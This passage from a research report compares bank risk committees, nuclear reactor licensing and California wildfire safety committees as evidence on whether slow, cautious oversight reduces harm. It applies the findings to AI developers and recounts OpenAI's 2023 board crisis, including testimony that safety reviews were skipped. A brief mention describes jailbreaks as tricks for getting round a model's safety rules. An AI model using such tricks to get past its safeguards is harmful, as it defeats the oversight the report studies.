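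These are still comparisons between banks that made different choices. A board that becomes more worried about losses may create a committee, recruit experts for it and cut back on dangerous lending, all in the same year. The committee would then be a sign of the board's caution and not necessarily the cause of the lower losses. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Hines and Peters. It looked at financial firms that formed risk committees voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 and concluded that the committees' effect was largely symbolic.

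Better oversight may lead a company to take more risk. Stulz and colleagues argue that a board with more confidence in its risk estimates may reasonably let managers go further. This could benefit shareholders, who want to be paid for the risks they take rather than to keep risk as low as possible. The sociologists Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found in a 2017 study that banks used more derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. They attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people feel freer to take risks once they have done something that seems responsible. An AI company with a new safety committee could likewise release more powerful models, either because it can now test them properly or merely because it feels that somebody is looking after safety.

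### How committees spend their time

Share prices cannot show whether a committee challenges managers or just approves what they propose. To find out, Stulz and colleagues interviewed the chairs of 19 risk committees in 2017, 14 of them at banks, for more than two hours on average.

The chairs described their job as more than ceremonial. All 18 who answered the question dealt mainly with the chief risk officer, usually both in person and by phone, and none complained that the chief executive obstructed direct contact with risk staff. The researchers later used two language models to classify the 14 bank transcripts. In every transcript with clear evidence on the point, the committee's chair or members talked to the risk officer outside board meetings without the chief executive present. One chair said that as the relationship improves, surprises "end up being communicated early". No chair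 wanted to hand the risk committee's work back to the audit committee, even where Dodd-Frank had prompted the board to create the risk committee.

But the chairs estimated that their committees spent an average of 53.7% of meeting time on regulatory matters, such as responding to the last inspection and preparing for the next. It is less clear whether this crowded out other work. One language model classified 38% of the transcripts with relevant evidence as describing committees with enough time for new and developing issues, while the other classified 75% that way. Stulz and colleagues think the burden varied a lot and was heaviest at banks subject to stress tests.

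The chairs also reported very little conflict. When asked how often the committee disagreed with management about elements of risk policy, their answers averaged 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. They rated the difficulty of keeping a healthy scepticism towards managers at 2 out of 5.

The low figure could mean that committees and managers work well together. If the chair and the risk officer talk every week, they can settle most disagreements before a meeting, and managers who know what the committee will reject may not bother to propose it. Also, the question was about policy, which boards set only occasionally, not particular loans or trades. A committee could accept the general policy and still object to how managers apply it.

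But chairs who deferred to managers would give the same answer. The chairs were assessing their own independence, and the 19 who agreed to talk came from a list of 203 firms. Many committee members have spent their careers in finance, so they may share managers' assumptions about which risks are normal. One chair praised a committee that included two serving chief executives and a retired one. Chief executives know how large institutions fail, but they may sympathise with a fellow chief executive who wants freedom to act.

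The chairs' private contact with risk officers makes pure rubber-stamping unlikely, but it does not show that the committees would resist a determined chief executive. Comparing managers' first drafts with the policies the committee approved would provide better evidence, as would checking whether disagreements became more common as a bank took on more risk.

### Risk officers with real power

A study from 2013 gives the strongest support for internal risk controls. Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent a bank's risk management was. It combines six facts:

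- whether the bank had a chief risk officer or someone in an equivalent job;
- whether that person was an executive officer of the bank;
- whether they were among its five highest-paid executives;
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether the board committee responsible for risk included an independent director with experience in banking or finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average for other banks.

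Principal component analysis, a statistical method, combines these items into one number. It gives the most weight to items that tend to rise and fall together, on the assumption that they reflect a common underlying strength.

The sample covers 72 listed banks, which held 78% of US banking assets at the end of 2007. Banks that scored higher on the index just before the financial crisis had lower tail risk during it, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns. From 1995 to 2010, banks with higher scores in one year had lower tail risk in the next. The average bank's share price fell by 4.7% on its worst days. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a fall of 4.1% to 4.4%, depending on the method, which is a modest improvement but a valuable one for a bank close to failure.

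Compulsory committees and risk officers did not reduce risk, but this index predicted lower risk. The most likely reason is that it measures how much power risk managers have, as well as whether a bank has them. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a risk officer, under Ellul and Yerramilli's broad definition of the job, but a year later only 43.5% had one among their five highest-paid executives. A law can require a bank to have a risk officer without giving that officer enough power to stop a profitable trader. Consistent with this explanation, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), cited by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference.

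Four of the six items in the index describe an executive inside the bank, and only two describe the directors who oversee it. The study is therefore better evidence for the value of a powerful risk officer than for that of cautious outside directors. The two may depend on each other, since a committee gets most of its information from the risk officer, and a risk officer who loses an argument with the chief executive needs a committee to appeal to.

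Ellul and Yerramilli recognise that a cautious culture might lead a bank both to avoid dangerous investments and to pay its risk officer well. Banks that suffered badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the next decade, and did not strengthen it any more than other banks did. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk persists and shapes its controls. To test whether the controls themselves also reduce risk, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference in culture, and used further statistical methods to allow for changing attitudes. Stronger controls were still linked to lower risk. They conclude that changing attitudes cannot explain the whole link, but think both explanations are partly true.

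### A study that found a benefit from the mandate

Jiang and Ji (2023), in *Risk management committee and bank performance*, found that the Dodd-Frank committees did make banks less risky, and that they also improved banks' loans and raised their profits. The reduction in risk was greater at banks with more diversified assets. More independent members, more members in total and more frequent meetings also helped.

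The studies probably disagree because they separate the effect of the committees from the effects of the rest of the law in different ways. Jiang and Ji combined difference-in-differences with instrumental variables. They used the Act to predict which banks would establish a committee, then estimated how risk changed as a result. This gives the right answer only if the Act did not affect those banks' risk in any other way. But the Act also introduced stress tests and limits on trading. If these restrained the banks that had to create committees more than the banks in the comparison group, the estimated effect of the committees would include a reduction in risk that the other rules caused.

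Balasubramanyan and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing banks that were all large enough to fall under the mandate. But the banks that already had committees had been through a rougher crisis, which weakens the comparison. Neither study settles the matter alone, but together they make a stronger case against a large effect. Two teams found no such effect using several measures of risk, and the comparison of banks just above and below $10 billion does not depend on the banks that already had committees.

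Jiang and Ji's more detailed findings fit more easily with the other work, because a committee that meets often and has independent members resembles the active, experienced committees that score well on Ellul and Yerramilli's index.

### What expert directors want

*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis and performed worse during it. The researchers attribute this to the experts' support for risks that looked profitable for shareholders at the time. They did not find that powerful chief executives had simply picked experts who would agree with them.

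This is compatible with the finding that banks with expert risk committees had fewer bad loans. Experts are better at telling good risks from bad ones, and they might use that skill to avoid losses or to approve complicated investments that a less confident director would have refused. In signal detection terms, expertise raises a reviewer's sensitivity, but the threshold for approval still depends on the reviewer's aims.

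Wishnick argues that the Fed has done little to change those aims. Dodd-Frank was meant to protect the public from bank failures, but the Fed's rules mostly prescribe procedures, such as reviewing policies, receiving reports and keeping minutes. Only the rules on the risk of running out of cash require committees to put the safety of the bank or the financial system first. The committee charters of 10 of the 16 largest banks do not mention safety, soundness or financial stability.

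Risk committee members' pay gives them the same incentives as other directors. At JPMorgan Chase in 2023, each director received $100,000 in cash and $250,000 in shares, and members of the risk committee received $15,000 more. At all the large banks Wishnick examined, risk committee members were paid in the same basic mix of cash and shares as other directors. A director who holds a lot of shares wants the bank to survive, but also gains from profitable risks whose worst consequences would fall on others.

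Some charters take a different approach. JPMorgan's requires its risk committee to try to preserve the safety and soundness of the group's insured banks. Nobody has yet shown that banks with such wording have fewer losses, and it might have little effect on directors whose pay and professional training work against that duty.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had a risk committee, experts to serve on it and a regulator that knew of serious problems. It still failed in March 2023, in what was then the second-largest bank failure in US history.

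Technology companies deposited money with the bank at low interest rates, and the bank invested much of it in government bonds that paid slightly more. The US government was very unlikely to default on those bonds, but they paid a fixed rate for years. When the Fed raised interest rates to fight inflation, depositors wanted higher rates than the bonds paid. The market value of the bonds also fell, so the bank could not sell them without a loss. Banks have known about this danger for decades, and it caused much of the trouble in the US savings and loan crisis of the 1980s.

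Wishnick finds that the risk committee had plenty of experts and did a lot of monitoring in the bank's last year. Yet it tolerated breaches of the bank's own risk limits and approved transactions that increased its exposure to rising rates. Rescuing the depositors cost the federal deposit insurance fund $16.1 billion.

In April 2023, the Fed published its own review, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The bank had gone without a chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022, while interest rates were rising fast. The review found that managers had not given the full board adequate information about the bank's risks and that the board had not held them accountable. When the bank's models showed too much exposure to interest rates, managers changed the assumptions in the models and left much of the underlying risk in place.

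These findings fit the theory that a board learns what managers choose to tell it, but the directors still bear responsibility, because the committee knew that the bank had exceeded some of its limits and the post of risk officer was openly vacant. On Ellul and Yerramilli's index, the bank would have scored well for its directors' experience and badly for the standing of its risk officer.

The Fed's supervisors had noticed many of the problems. In May 2022 they formally criticised the board's oversight, the risk management programme and the internal auditors. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. The supervisors had begun preparing an enforcement agreement the previous summer but had not finished it. According to the review, they did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become, and when they found faults, they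 did too little to make the bank fix them quickly. The Fed has not brought an enforcement case against the bank or its directors over their oversight of financial risk, as Wishnick notes, although the deposit insurance agency has begun to sue under state law.

The supervisors' slowness was also a kind of caution. They gathered evidence, followed procedure and avoided confronting a bank that still looked healthy, which gave its managers more time to leave the problem unfixed. One failure cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that a careful process can delay the remedy as well as the danger.

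### From banks to AI developers

The findings about power and information seem likely to apply to AI companies, because they depend more on how organisations work than on banking itself. A law that only required every AI developer to have a safety committee would probably achieve little. It would have a better chance if the head of safety were a senior executive with direct access to the committee, and if a regulator were willing to act when the company ignored them. The finding about time also applies, because a committee that spends half its meetings proving it has followed the rules has less time to ask about dangers the rules do not mention.

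It is hard to say whether AI companies' existing overseers resemble the voluntary bank committees or the compulsory ones. Anthropic chose to create its trust and OpenAI chose to create its Safety and Security Committee, but the committee's later powers were part of a deal with two state attorneys general. Even if both count as voluntary, voluntary bank committees may have a better record only because of the kind of bank that wanted one.

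Three differences make the comparison with banks less reliable, the most obvious being that banks have data on losses. Ellul and Yerramilli could use 16 years of share prices to check whether banks with stronger risk management had smaller falls on bad days, and a bank's committee can compare last year's default forecasts with actual defaults. An AI company's committee has no such record for catastrophes, so it could be badly wrong for years without finding out.

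Banks also have capital rules, which require shareholders to put up enough money to absorb a certain amount of loss. A regulator can demand more capital without knowing which loans will go bad, so the protection works even when a committee misses the danger. Stulz and colleagues found that banks with more capital were less likely to create a risk committee, which suggests that boards treat the two as partial substitutes. AI developers have no equivalent, since money set aside in advance could compensate some victims of an AI-assisted attack but could not undo it. An AI safety committee's mistakes may therefore matter more than a bank committee's. The results from Dodd-Frank might also understate what a good committee could achieve in AI, because banks already had many other safeguards.

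Finally, bank shareholders bear part of the loss when a bank fails, so even a selfish board has some reason to prevent disasters, and share prices reflect at least some of the danger to the public. But the shareholders of an AI company might lose very little from a harm that nobody can trace to its model. An expert, independent committee devoted to shareholders could reduce the company's own tail risk, as some voluntary bank committees seem to have done, and leave the risk to outsiders largely unchanged. OpenAI's rule that directors must consider only the mission on safety matters is meant to prevent this, and it goes further than most of the bank charters Wishnick examined.

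The evidence on expertise may also not apply to overseers from another industry. The banks with fewer bad loans had risk committee members who had studied finance or managed financial risks, so their expertise matched the risks they oversaw. A banker on an AI company's board knows how a committee should question a risk officer, but may not be able to judge the answers.

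## Did slow, stable oversight make power utilities safer?

Power utilities offer a more direct test than banks of whether cautious oversight reduces harm. Utilities can cause deaths, through a reactor accident or a wildfire, and not just the financial losses that follow a bank failure. Regulators also count the smaller faults that might lead to such accidents.

A regulated utility supplies electricity to an area where it has little or no competition. A state commission sets its prices so that customers cover its costs and investors earn a steady return. If the utility runs a nuclear plant, it also answers to a federal safety regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut the plant. This arrangement strongly favors stability, since the utility's managers have little to gain from taking risks or moving quickly.

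The evidence that slow, stable oversight made power utilities safer is mixed. Reactors that waited longer for permission to operate later reported fewer minor incidents, but those that waited longer for permission to build did not. Reactors did not become less safe after losing the protection of regulated prices. A California law required utilities to have expert safety committees on their boards. The state's largest utility later started far fewer fires, but mostly because it changed the settings on its power lines.

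### Slow licensing of nuclear reactors

For decades an American utility needed a permit to build a reactor and then a separate licence to operate it. Regulators usually reviewed the licence application while builders were finishing the plant. In July 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the regulator must write its own environmental impact statements instead of relying on the utilities' reports. Reviews had been getting longer since the late 1960s, and after the ruling they became much longer. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, measured the increase and checked whether reactors with longer reviews ran more safely.

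| Type of review | Average if finished before the ruling | Average if under way at the ruling | Average if begun after the ruling | Link with later incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction permit | 14 months | 40 months | 33 months | None detected |
| Operating licence | 21 months | 46 months | 82 months | Longer reviews went with fewer incidents |

The incidents come from reports that the operators of 115 reactors had to file between 1984 and 2020. They include unplanned shutdowns, failures of safety equipment and releases of radiation above the permitted limit. Few were serious. Benson compared reactors in the same year and allowed for their size and age, the experience of the firms that built them, and the politics of the state.

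A 1% longer review of the operating licence was associated with 0.4% fewer reports. If that relationship holds for larger changes, doubling the review time implies 24% fewer reports (2^−0.4 ≈ 0.76), and the increase from 21 months to 82 implies 42% fewer. The average reactor has filed about four reports a year since 2001, so a doubling would now mean about one fewer report per reactor per year.

Benson warns that these figures do not establish cause. Reactors were not randomly assigned to long reviews, and the length of a review is an imperfect measure of scrutiny. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, for example, the utility applied for its licences and then suspended construction, so the reviews were extraordinarily long for reasons that had little to do with scrutiny. Owners who waited longer also had more time to learn from accidents elsewhere, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island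 in 1979.

However, some of the obvious alternative explanations do not fit. Longer reviews went with fewer incidents, whereas we would expect more if regulators had simply spent longer on badly built plants. The estimate also stayed at 0.4 when Benson controlled for each plant's cost and the total length of the project. Other variations of the analysis gave estimates from 0.27 to 0.51, which means that doubling the review time would be associated with 17% to 30% fewer reports.

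The two types of review may differ in effect because they covered different things. Utilities often started building before they had finished the design, so regulators saw less detail at the construction stage. The most important design improvements, such as better emergency cooling, applied to every reactor, so comparing reactors cannot detect their benefit. Benson guesses that the operating review mattered because it set procedures and limits for a particular plant. Much of the extra time for construction permits probably came from new environmental paperwork and a queue of applications.

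Political opposition also caused delay. Licensing cases tended to take longer when state governments filed more documents, but the reactors involved did not go on to report fewer incidents. Benson suspects that many states objected mainly to a plant's location, because they thought the area could not be evacuated in an emergency. Such an objection may be sound, but it does not improve the reactor's equipment. An earlier study by Linda Cohen, which Benson builds on, found that hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections to construction permits. Cohen nevertheless attributed most of the delay to the regulator's own doubts about safety.

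Nuclear regulation has a precedent for appointing outsiders, such as bankers and generals, to oversee AI companies. In August 1971 President Nixon replaced the head of the Atomic Energy Commission (the NRC's predecessor), Glenn Seaborg, a chemist who had worked on the atomic bomb, with James Schlesinger, an economist. Schlesinger soon told the industry not to expect the commission to fight its battles. An outsider may find it easier to take that position than someone who has spent a career building up the technology. But Schlesinger had a large technical staff to examine the reactors, while Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's directors have no such staff unless the companies lend them one.

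If the result carries over to AI, it supports having experts spend time studying how a particular model will behave in use, including what limits its developer should place on it. It is not evidence for delay in itself. A three-month wait for a board to approve a document would resemble the slower construction permits, for which Benson found no safety benefit.

Even the 42% is small compared with the drop in incident reports after the reactors began to run. The typical reactor filed about 97% fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984. Benson found this decline within individual plants, so newer designs cannot explain it. Most of the measured improvement came from how people ran the reactors, long after they were licensed. Incident reports also depend on staff raising problems and managers acting on them, which did not always happen at plants such as Millstone and Davis-Besse.

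### When reactors lost their regulated prices

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many US states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent companies, which had to sell power at market prices. Critics expected the new owners to cut corners. If stable, protected businesses are safer, these reactors should have become more dangerous.

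*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) used difference-in-differences to compare the reactors that were sold with those that stayed under price regulation. The safety measures included fires, unplanned power changes that pointed to a malfunction, workers' exposure to radiation and serious enforcement actions by the regulator. Safety at the sold reactors held steady or improved relative to the others. The individual estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but they do not show the deterioration that critics had feared.

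The reactors' output also rose after the sales. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found an increase of about 10 percentage points, and *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) confirmed a substantial increase with more years of data. A reactor that runs for more hours has more opportunities to go wrong, so safety would have improved slightly even if the number of incidents had stayed the same.

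Hausman's explanation is that a shutdown costs a competitive owner more than it costs a regulated utility. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so a competitive owner earns a large profit on each unit of electricity. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $20 per megawatt-hour above its running costs. A day's shutdown loses 24,000 megawatt-hours, or $480,000, and a month's loses more than $14 million before repairs. A utility whose prices follow its costs can recover some of that money from customers. The competitive owner therefore has more reason to maintain its equipment well, which also keeps the reactor safe.

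This incentive only works if an unsafe plant has to close. A competitive owner with a lenient regulator could keep running a faulty reactor and collect the profit. Hausman argues that competition is no substitute for strict safety rules, especially since limited liability means the owner would not pay the full cost of a catastrophe. The incentive also weakens when a plant is about to close for good, because the owner has few future profits to protect. Hausman could not measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, only lesser events that presumably rise and fall with it.

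The improvement may also be smaller than Hausman estimated. Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined the data on emergency shutdowns in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* and corrected what they considered errors of method. The estimated effect of a sale became much smaller and less statistically significant. It was no longer significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. A real change in how companies run reactors should not depend so heavily on two years. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*, published in the same journal.

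In Benson's data, reactors that had left price regulation had about one-sixth fewer incident reports, which points the same way as the original finding. But these are largely the same reactors and sales, and Benson does not treat that figure as causal either. It seems reasonable to believe that the sales did not noticeably harm safety, and to remain unsure whether they improved it. Even Lei and Tsai's result gives some reason to doubt that a sheltered, slow-moving business is safer by nature.

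The sales changed the owners' incentives but left the NRC in place, so they are not evidence against a strong safety regulator. AI developers compete hard, as the new reactor owners did, but they face no equivalent of the NRC in the United States and can often keep selling a model after an incident. Competition could push them towards safety if a serious fault reliably forced them to withdraw the model and lose the revenue. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee might create some of that pressure if managers expected it to halt a release.

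### California's safety committees

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies electricity to much of northern and central California. Its equipment started several of the state's worst fires, and in 2019 it filed for bankruptcy with about $30 billion in wildfire liabilities. That July, the California Legislature passed *Assembly Bill No. 1054* (2019), known as AB 1054, which offers large electric utilities a safety certificate. If a fire later leads to huge claims, regulators will presume that a certified utility acted reasonably unless someone raises serious doubt.

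To obtain it, a utility must have a board safety committee "composed of members with relevant safety experience", according to the current text of the law on FindLaw. This is stricter than the Dodd-Frank rule for banks, which required only one member of the risk committee to have relevant experience. The utility must also have and carry out an approved wildfire prevention plan, follow the advice of its latest safety-culture assessment, report to regulators on safety at board level and tie executives' pay to safety. The law suggests that a company could deny executives all their incentive pay if it causes a catastrophic fire that kills someone.

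Utility Dive reported that California's utilities commission moved to demand details of the PG&E board's safety experience just after the company appointed a new chief executive and ten new directors. A consultant had recommended adding safety qualifications for directors. PG&E's board already had a committee for safety and nuclear matters, so AB 1054 could change who sat on it and what it had to report, but did not introduce board oversight of safety.

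PG&E's safety record did improve, but not immediately. The Dixie Fire, the second-largest in the state's history, began in July 2021, two years after the law. PG&E lists these catastrophic fires in its area, with investigations into the Mosquito and Sites fires still open when it compiled the list:

| Year | Catastrophic fire | Acres burned | Structures affected | Changes PG&E made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
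| 2021 | Dixie | 963,309 | 1,405 | Introduced faster power cut-offs and a plan to bury 10,000 miles of line |
| 2022 | Mosquito | 76,788 | 78 | Extended the faster cut-offs |
| 2023 | None | – | – | Added detectors for fallen lines |
| 2024 | Sites | 19,195 | 0 | Introduced real-time monitoring |

Large fires depend heavily on wind and luck, so the number of ignitions is a better measure of safety. PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026) records 57 reportable ignitions in areas of high fire risk in 2025, the fewest since full records began in 2015 and about 58% below the average for 2019 to 2021. Most of that earlier period came after AB 1054 had passed, so it is hard to credit the law's committee requirement with an immediate effect. PG&E attributes the recent decline mainly to planned power shutoffs and the new line settings.

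The settings make existing safety equipment more sensitive. When a branch touches a bare power line, current flows to the ground and can start a fire. With the new settings, the equipment cuts the power within a tenth of a second. PG&E tried the settings on about half of its high-risk area in 2021 and used them on all of it from 2022.

In *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs*, Warner, Callaway and Fowlie (2025) estimated how much each measure contributed. To predict how likely each section of the network was to start a fire, they trained a statistical model on weather, terrain and fires from 2015 to 2019, before most of PG&E's wildfire programmes began. They then compared sections and days with similar predicted risk but different protection. On a high-risk day, the settings reduced the chance that a section would start a fire by 82%. Extra tree-clearing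 reduced it by 48%, though the uncertainty range is 3% to 73%.

PG&E's measures prevented about 78 of every 100 fires that trees and branches touching lines would otherwise have caused in 2022 and 2023. The settings prevented about 62 of those, and planned shutoffs, tree-clearing and buried lines together prevented the other 16. A board committee could have reduced fires only by getting PG&E to adopt measures like these or carry them out better.

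The committee may have helped bring about the settings, but PG&E was also under pressure from others at the time. The company was on criminal probation after a fatal gas pipeline explosion in 2010, and the judge overseeing it, William Alsup, was investigating its part in the Dixie Fire. Insurance Journal (2021) reported that PG&E told Alsup its new settings would have cut power to the line suspected of starting that fire. Investors had also learned from the bankruptcy how much a bad fire season could cost them. AB 1054 applied to all of California's large utilities at once, so the state had no similar utilities outside the rule to compare them with.

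AB 1054 requires utilities to publish the committee's recommendations every quarter and to say what they did about them. A researcher could use these reports to check whether PG&E's committee asked for the faster settings before managers decided on them or endorsed them afterwards. Comparing California's utilities with those in other dry western states would help to separate the law's effect from that of the general fear of wildfires.

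California's three largest private utilities now spend about $9 billion a year on reducing wildfire risk, almost double what they spent in 2020. But the money did not always go where the danger was greatest. Inspectors found that PG&E had not put its riskiest lines first when it began extra tree-clearing. A competent safety committee should have caught this.

Price regulation also gives utilities a reason to prefer expensive solutions. PG&E earns a regulated return on what it invests, so burying a line can earn it a profit that changing a setting cannot. Burying a mile cost $4.3 million in 2020, and the full 10,000-mile plan could cost customers up to $60 billion. A buried line almost certainly won't start a fire, and it needs no power cuts to keep it safe, but it takes years to build. The settings protect many more miles in the meantime, and Warner and colleagues found that they cost far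 less per building saved. The stable business model may therefore have favoured the slower remedy.

Regulators now also monitor PG&E's safety culture and performance. Local News Matters' *CPUC approves plan to require frequent inspections of PG&E fire safety practices* (2025) reports that an independent evaluator will assess the company's safety culture every four years, with self-evaluations in the years between. The state utilities commission also tracks 32 measures of safety and reliability. PG&E's *Safety and Operational Metrics Report* (2026) says the company met expectations on all 32. That is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because PG&E proposes its own targets and aims to set them at the level that would indicate poor performance or insufficient progress. An outside audit in 2025 found significant errors in PG&E's data on outages, fallen lines and missed inspections. PG&E's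 summary of the audit lists no such errors in its counts of fires.

### What the power cuts cost

PG&E's settings made the network safer but its electricity less reliable. The company lowered the threshold at which its equipment shuts off power, so an animal or a harmless fault can now cause an outage too. In 2025, customers who lost power on the protected lines waited an average of 137 minutes for it to return.

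Planned shutoffs affect more people at once. PG&E turns off lines before a dangerous windstorm, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Its early shutoffs were very broad. PG&E's *Wildfire safety progress* reports about 653,000 customers affected across six shutoffs in 2020, already far fewer than in 2019. Filsinger Energy Partners (2025), which monitors PG&E for the state, recorded five shutoffs between November 2024 and January 2025. The largest cut off 21,357 customers, and PG&E notified fewer than 600 customers about each of the others.

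Weather explains some of the difference between years, but PG&E also became better at choosing which lines to turn off. It has since adjusted its line settings to reduce false alarms and installed detectors for the fallen lines that the settings can miss. These changes help PG&E tell dangerous faults from harmless ones. Better detectors would do the same for an AI company that automatically suspends accounts or stops agents for suspicious behavior.

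A precautionary blackout can endanger people who depend on electric medical devices, which is one reason PG&E gives some customers batteries. Caution can therefore cause injuries, which are easy to overlook because they seldom resemble the disaster it is meant to prevent.

Japan's response to the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 is a much larger example. Over the following years the country stopped all its reactors and replaced their output mainly with imported fossil fuels. Electricity became more expensive, so people used less of it, and some heated their homes less in winter. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) used regional differences in price increases to estimate that about 1,280 people died as a result between 2011 and 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which contain 28% of its population. They concluded that the shutdown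 had probably killed more people than the accident.

That estimate leaves out deaths from air pollution, which would strengthen the case against the shutdown, and any accident the shutdown prevented, which would weaken it. The Japanese government had just learned that a tsunami could overwhelm a plant's defences, so stopping similar plants for inspection was defensible. The longer they stayed closed after engineers had checked and repaired them, the harder the policy was to justify on safety grounds. The same would be true if a developer held back an AI model after testing had finished, when doctors could be using it to diagnose patients.

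### The turn towards faster licensing

US policy now treats slow nuclear licensing as a harm in itself. In Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, President Trump accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks with too little regard for the harm its caution causes. He ordered the commission to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. The order also calls for fixed deadlines, including 18 months for a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor. The commission had until November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules.

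Benson's results offer some guidance on how such a policy might affect safety. Eighteen months is less than a quarter of the average length of operating-licence reviews that began after the Calvert Cliffs ruling. Putting that ratio into Benson's formula to predict a surge in incidents would be a mistake, because the old reviews ran alongside construction and included long periods when the utility, not the regulator, caused the delay. A new applicant can also seek a combined licence to build and operate, and no reactor licensed that way had begun operating when Benson wrote.

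The risk depends on which work the NRC cuts to meet its deadlines. Eliminating duplicate environmental paperwork, or reusing the review of a standard design, might save years without making a reactor more dangerous. Shortening the review of how a particular plant will run would cut into the part of the old process that was measurably linked to fewer incidents. Because reactors take years to build and serious accidents are rare, useful data on plants licensed under the new deadlines will probably not be available until the 2030s.

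## What did OpenAI's 2023 board crisis change about who oversees AI labs?

AI has no equivalent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so restraining managers falls largely to each company's own directors and trustees. OpenAI's directors used their most drastic power on 17 November 2023, when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later he was back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

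The OpenAI directors replaced after the 2023 crisis worried about the harm AI might do. They lost the dispute largely because they had too little support inside the company and explained themselves badly. Their successors had much more experience running large institutions, but most had much less experience with AI safety. Anthropic appointed similar people without a similar crisis, so the crisis is probably not the only reason for the change.

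### Four days in November

In 2023 OpenAI's board governed a nonprofit that controlled the business. Three of its six members were co-founders: Altman, the chairman Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University. According to the 2023 article *Non-profit motives*, a majority of directors could add or remove members, and the board answered only to itself. Investors had no vote. When Sutskever sided with the three outsiders, they had the four votes needed for a majority.

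OpenAI (2023) announced that a board review had found that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with the board, which hindered its work. The statement gave no examples. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, but said he would stay at the company and report to her. Brockman quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report of three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

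Over the next few days more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed it too. Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion that year, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone else who wanted to join them. Microsoft could not outvote the board, but its offer made the staff's threat credible because employees could move together to a company that had plenty of computing power and already held rights to some of OpenAI's technology. If they had left, the board would have kept legal control of an organisation with almost no staff.

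The two sides settled on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, though not yet as a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined the board.

### What the directors said they had not been told

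The fullest account of the directors' reasons came out in the spring of 2026, when a federal court in Oakland, California, heard a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit's mission to enrich themselves. His lawyers played recordings of sworn testimony by Toner and McCauley.

According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, Toner said Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. Several of her complaints concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a group OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review potentially risky models before release. After GPT-4 came out, she learned that Microsoft had released a version without that group's approval. In November 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review, and Altman told the directors it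 didn't need one. Toner said she had become "used to the board not being informed about things".

She also described a dispute with Altman over a paper she co-wrote in October 2023. The paper mentioned criticism of OpenAI over jailbreaks, tricks for getting round a model's safety rules. Altman told her the content concerned him because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. By her account, his caution on OpenAI's behalf conflicted with her wish to discuss a danger openly.

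McCauley testified about trust more generally. Piedmont Exedra reports that she listed resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders. She said "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She thought the nonprofit structure could work only if managers kept the board informed.

Shivon Zilis, who had left the board earlier in 2023, was uneasy about a proposed deal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. Both had disclosed that interest and did not vote, but Zilis still thought the deal was a "major bet on a speculative technology", unlike others the board had considered. So her complaint was more about judgment and a conflict of interest than missing information.

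These witnesses were not neutral. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats, and Zilis has four children with Musk, whose lawyers chose which parts of the depositions to play. But the board had publicly complained about Altman's candour on the day it dismissed him, so the complaint was not invented for the lawsuit. In Adams and Ferreira's theory of boards, a chief executive who fears interference tells the directors less, and the testimony describes similar behaviour. It can't establish that the directors' toughness was the cause, because Altman might have told a friendlier board just as little.

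At the trial, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert, was asked to assume that an executive had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and wrongly said that none was needed. He said a board cannot accept such conduct, even if the model turns out to be safe. If this did happen, his argument is persuasive, because directors who depend on managers for information cannot tell a harmless omission from a dangerous one.

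### Altman's answer and the verdict

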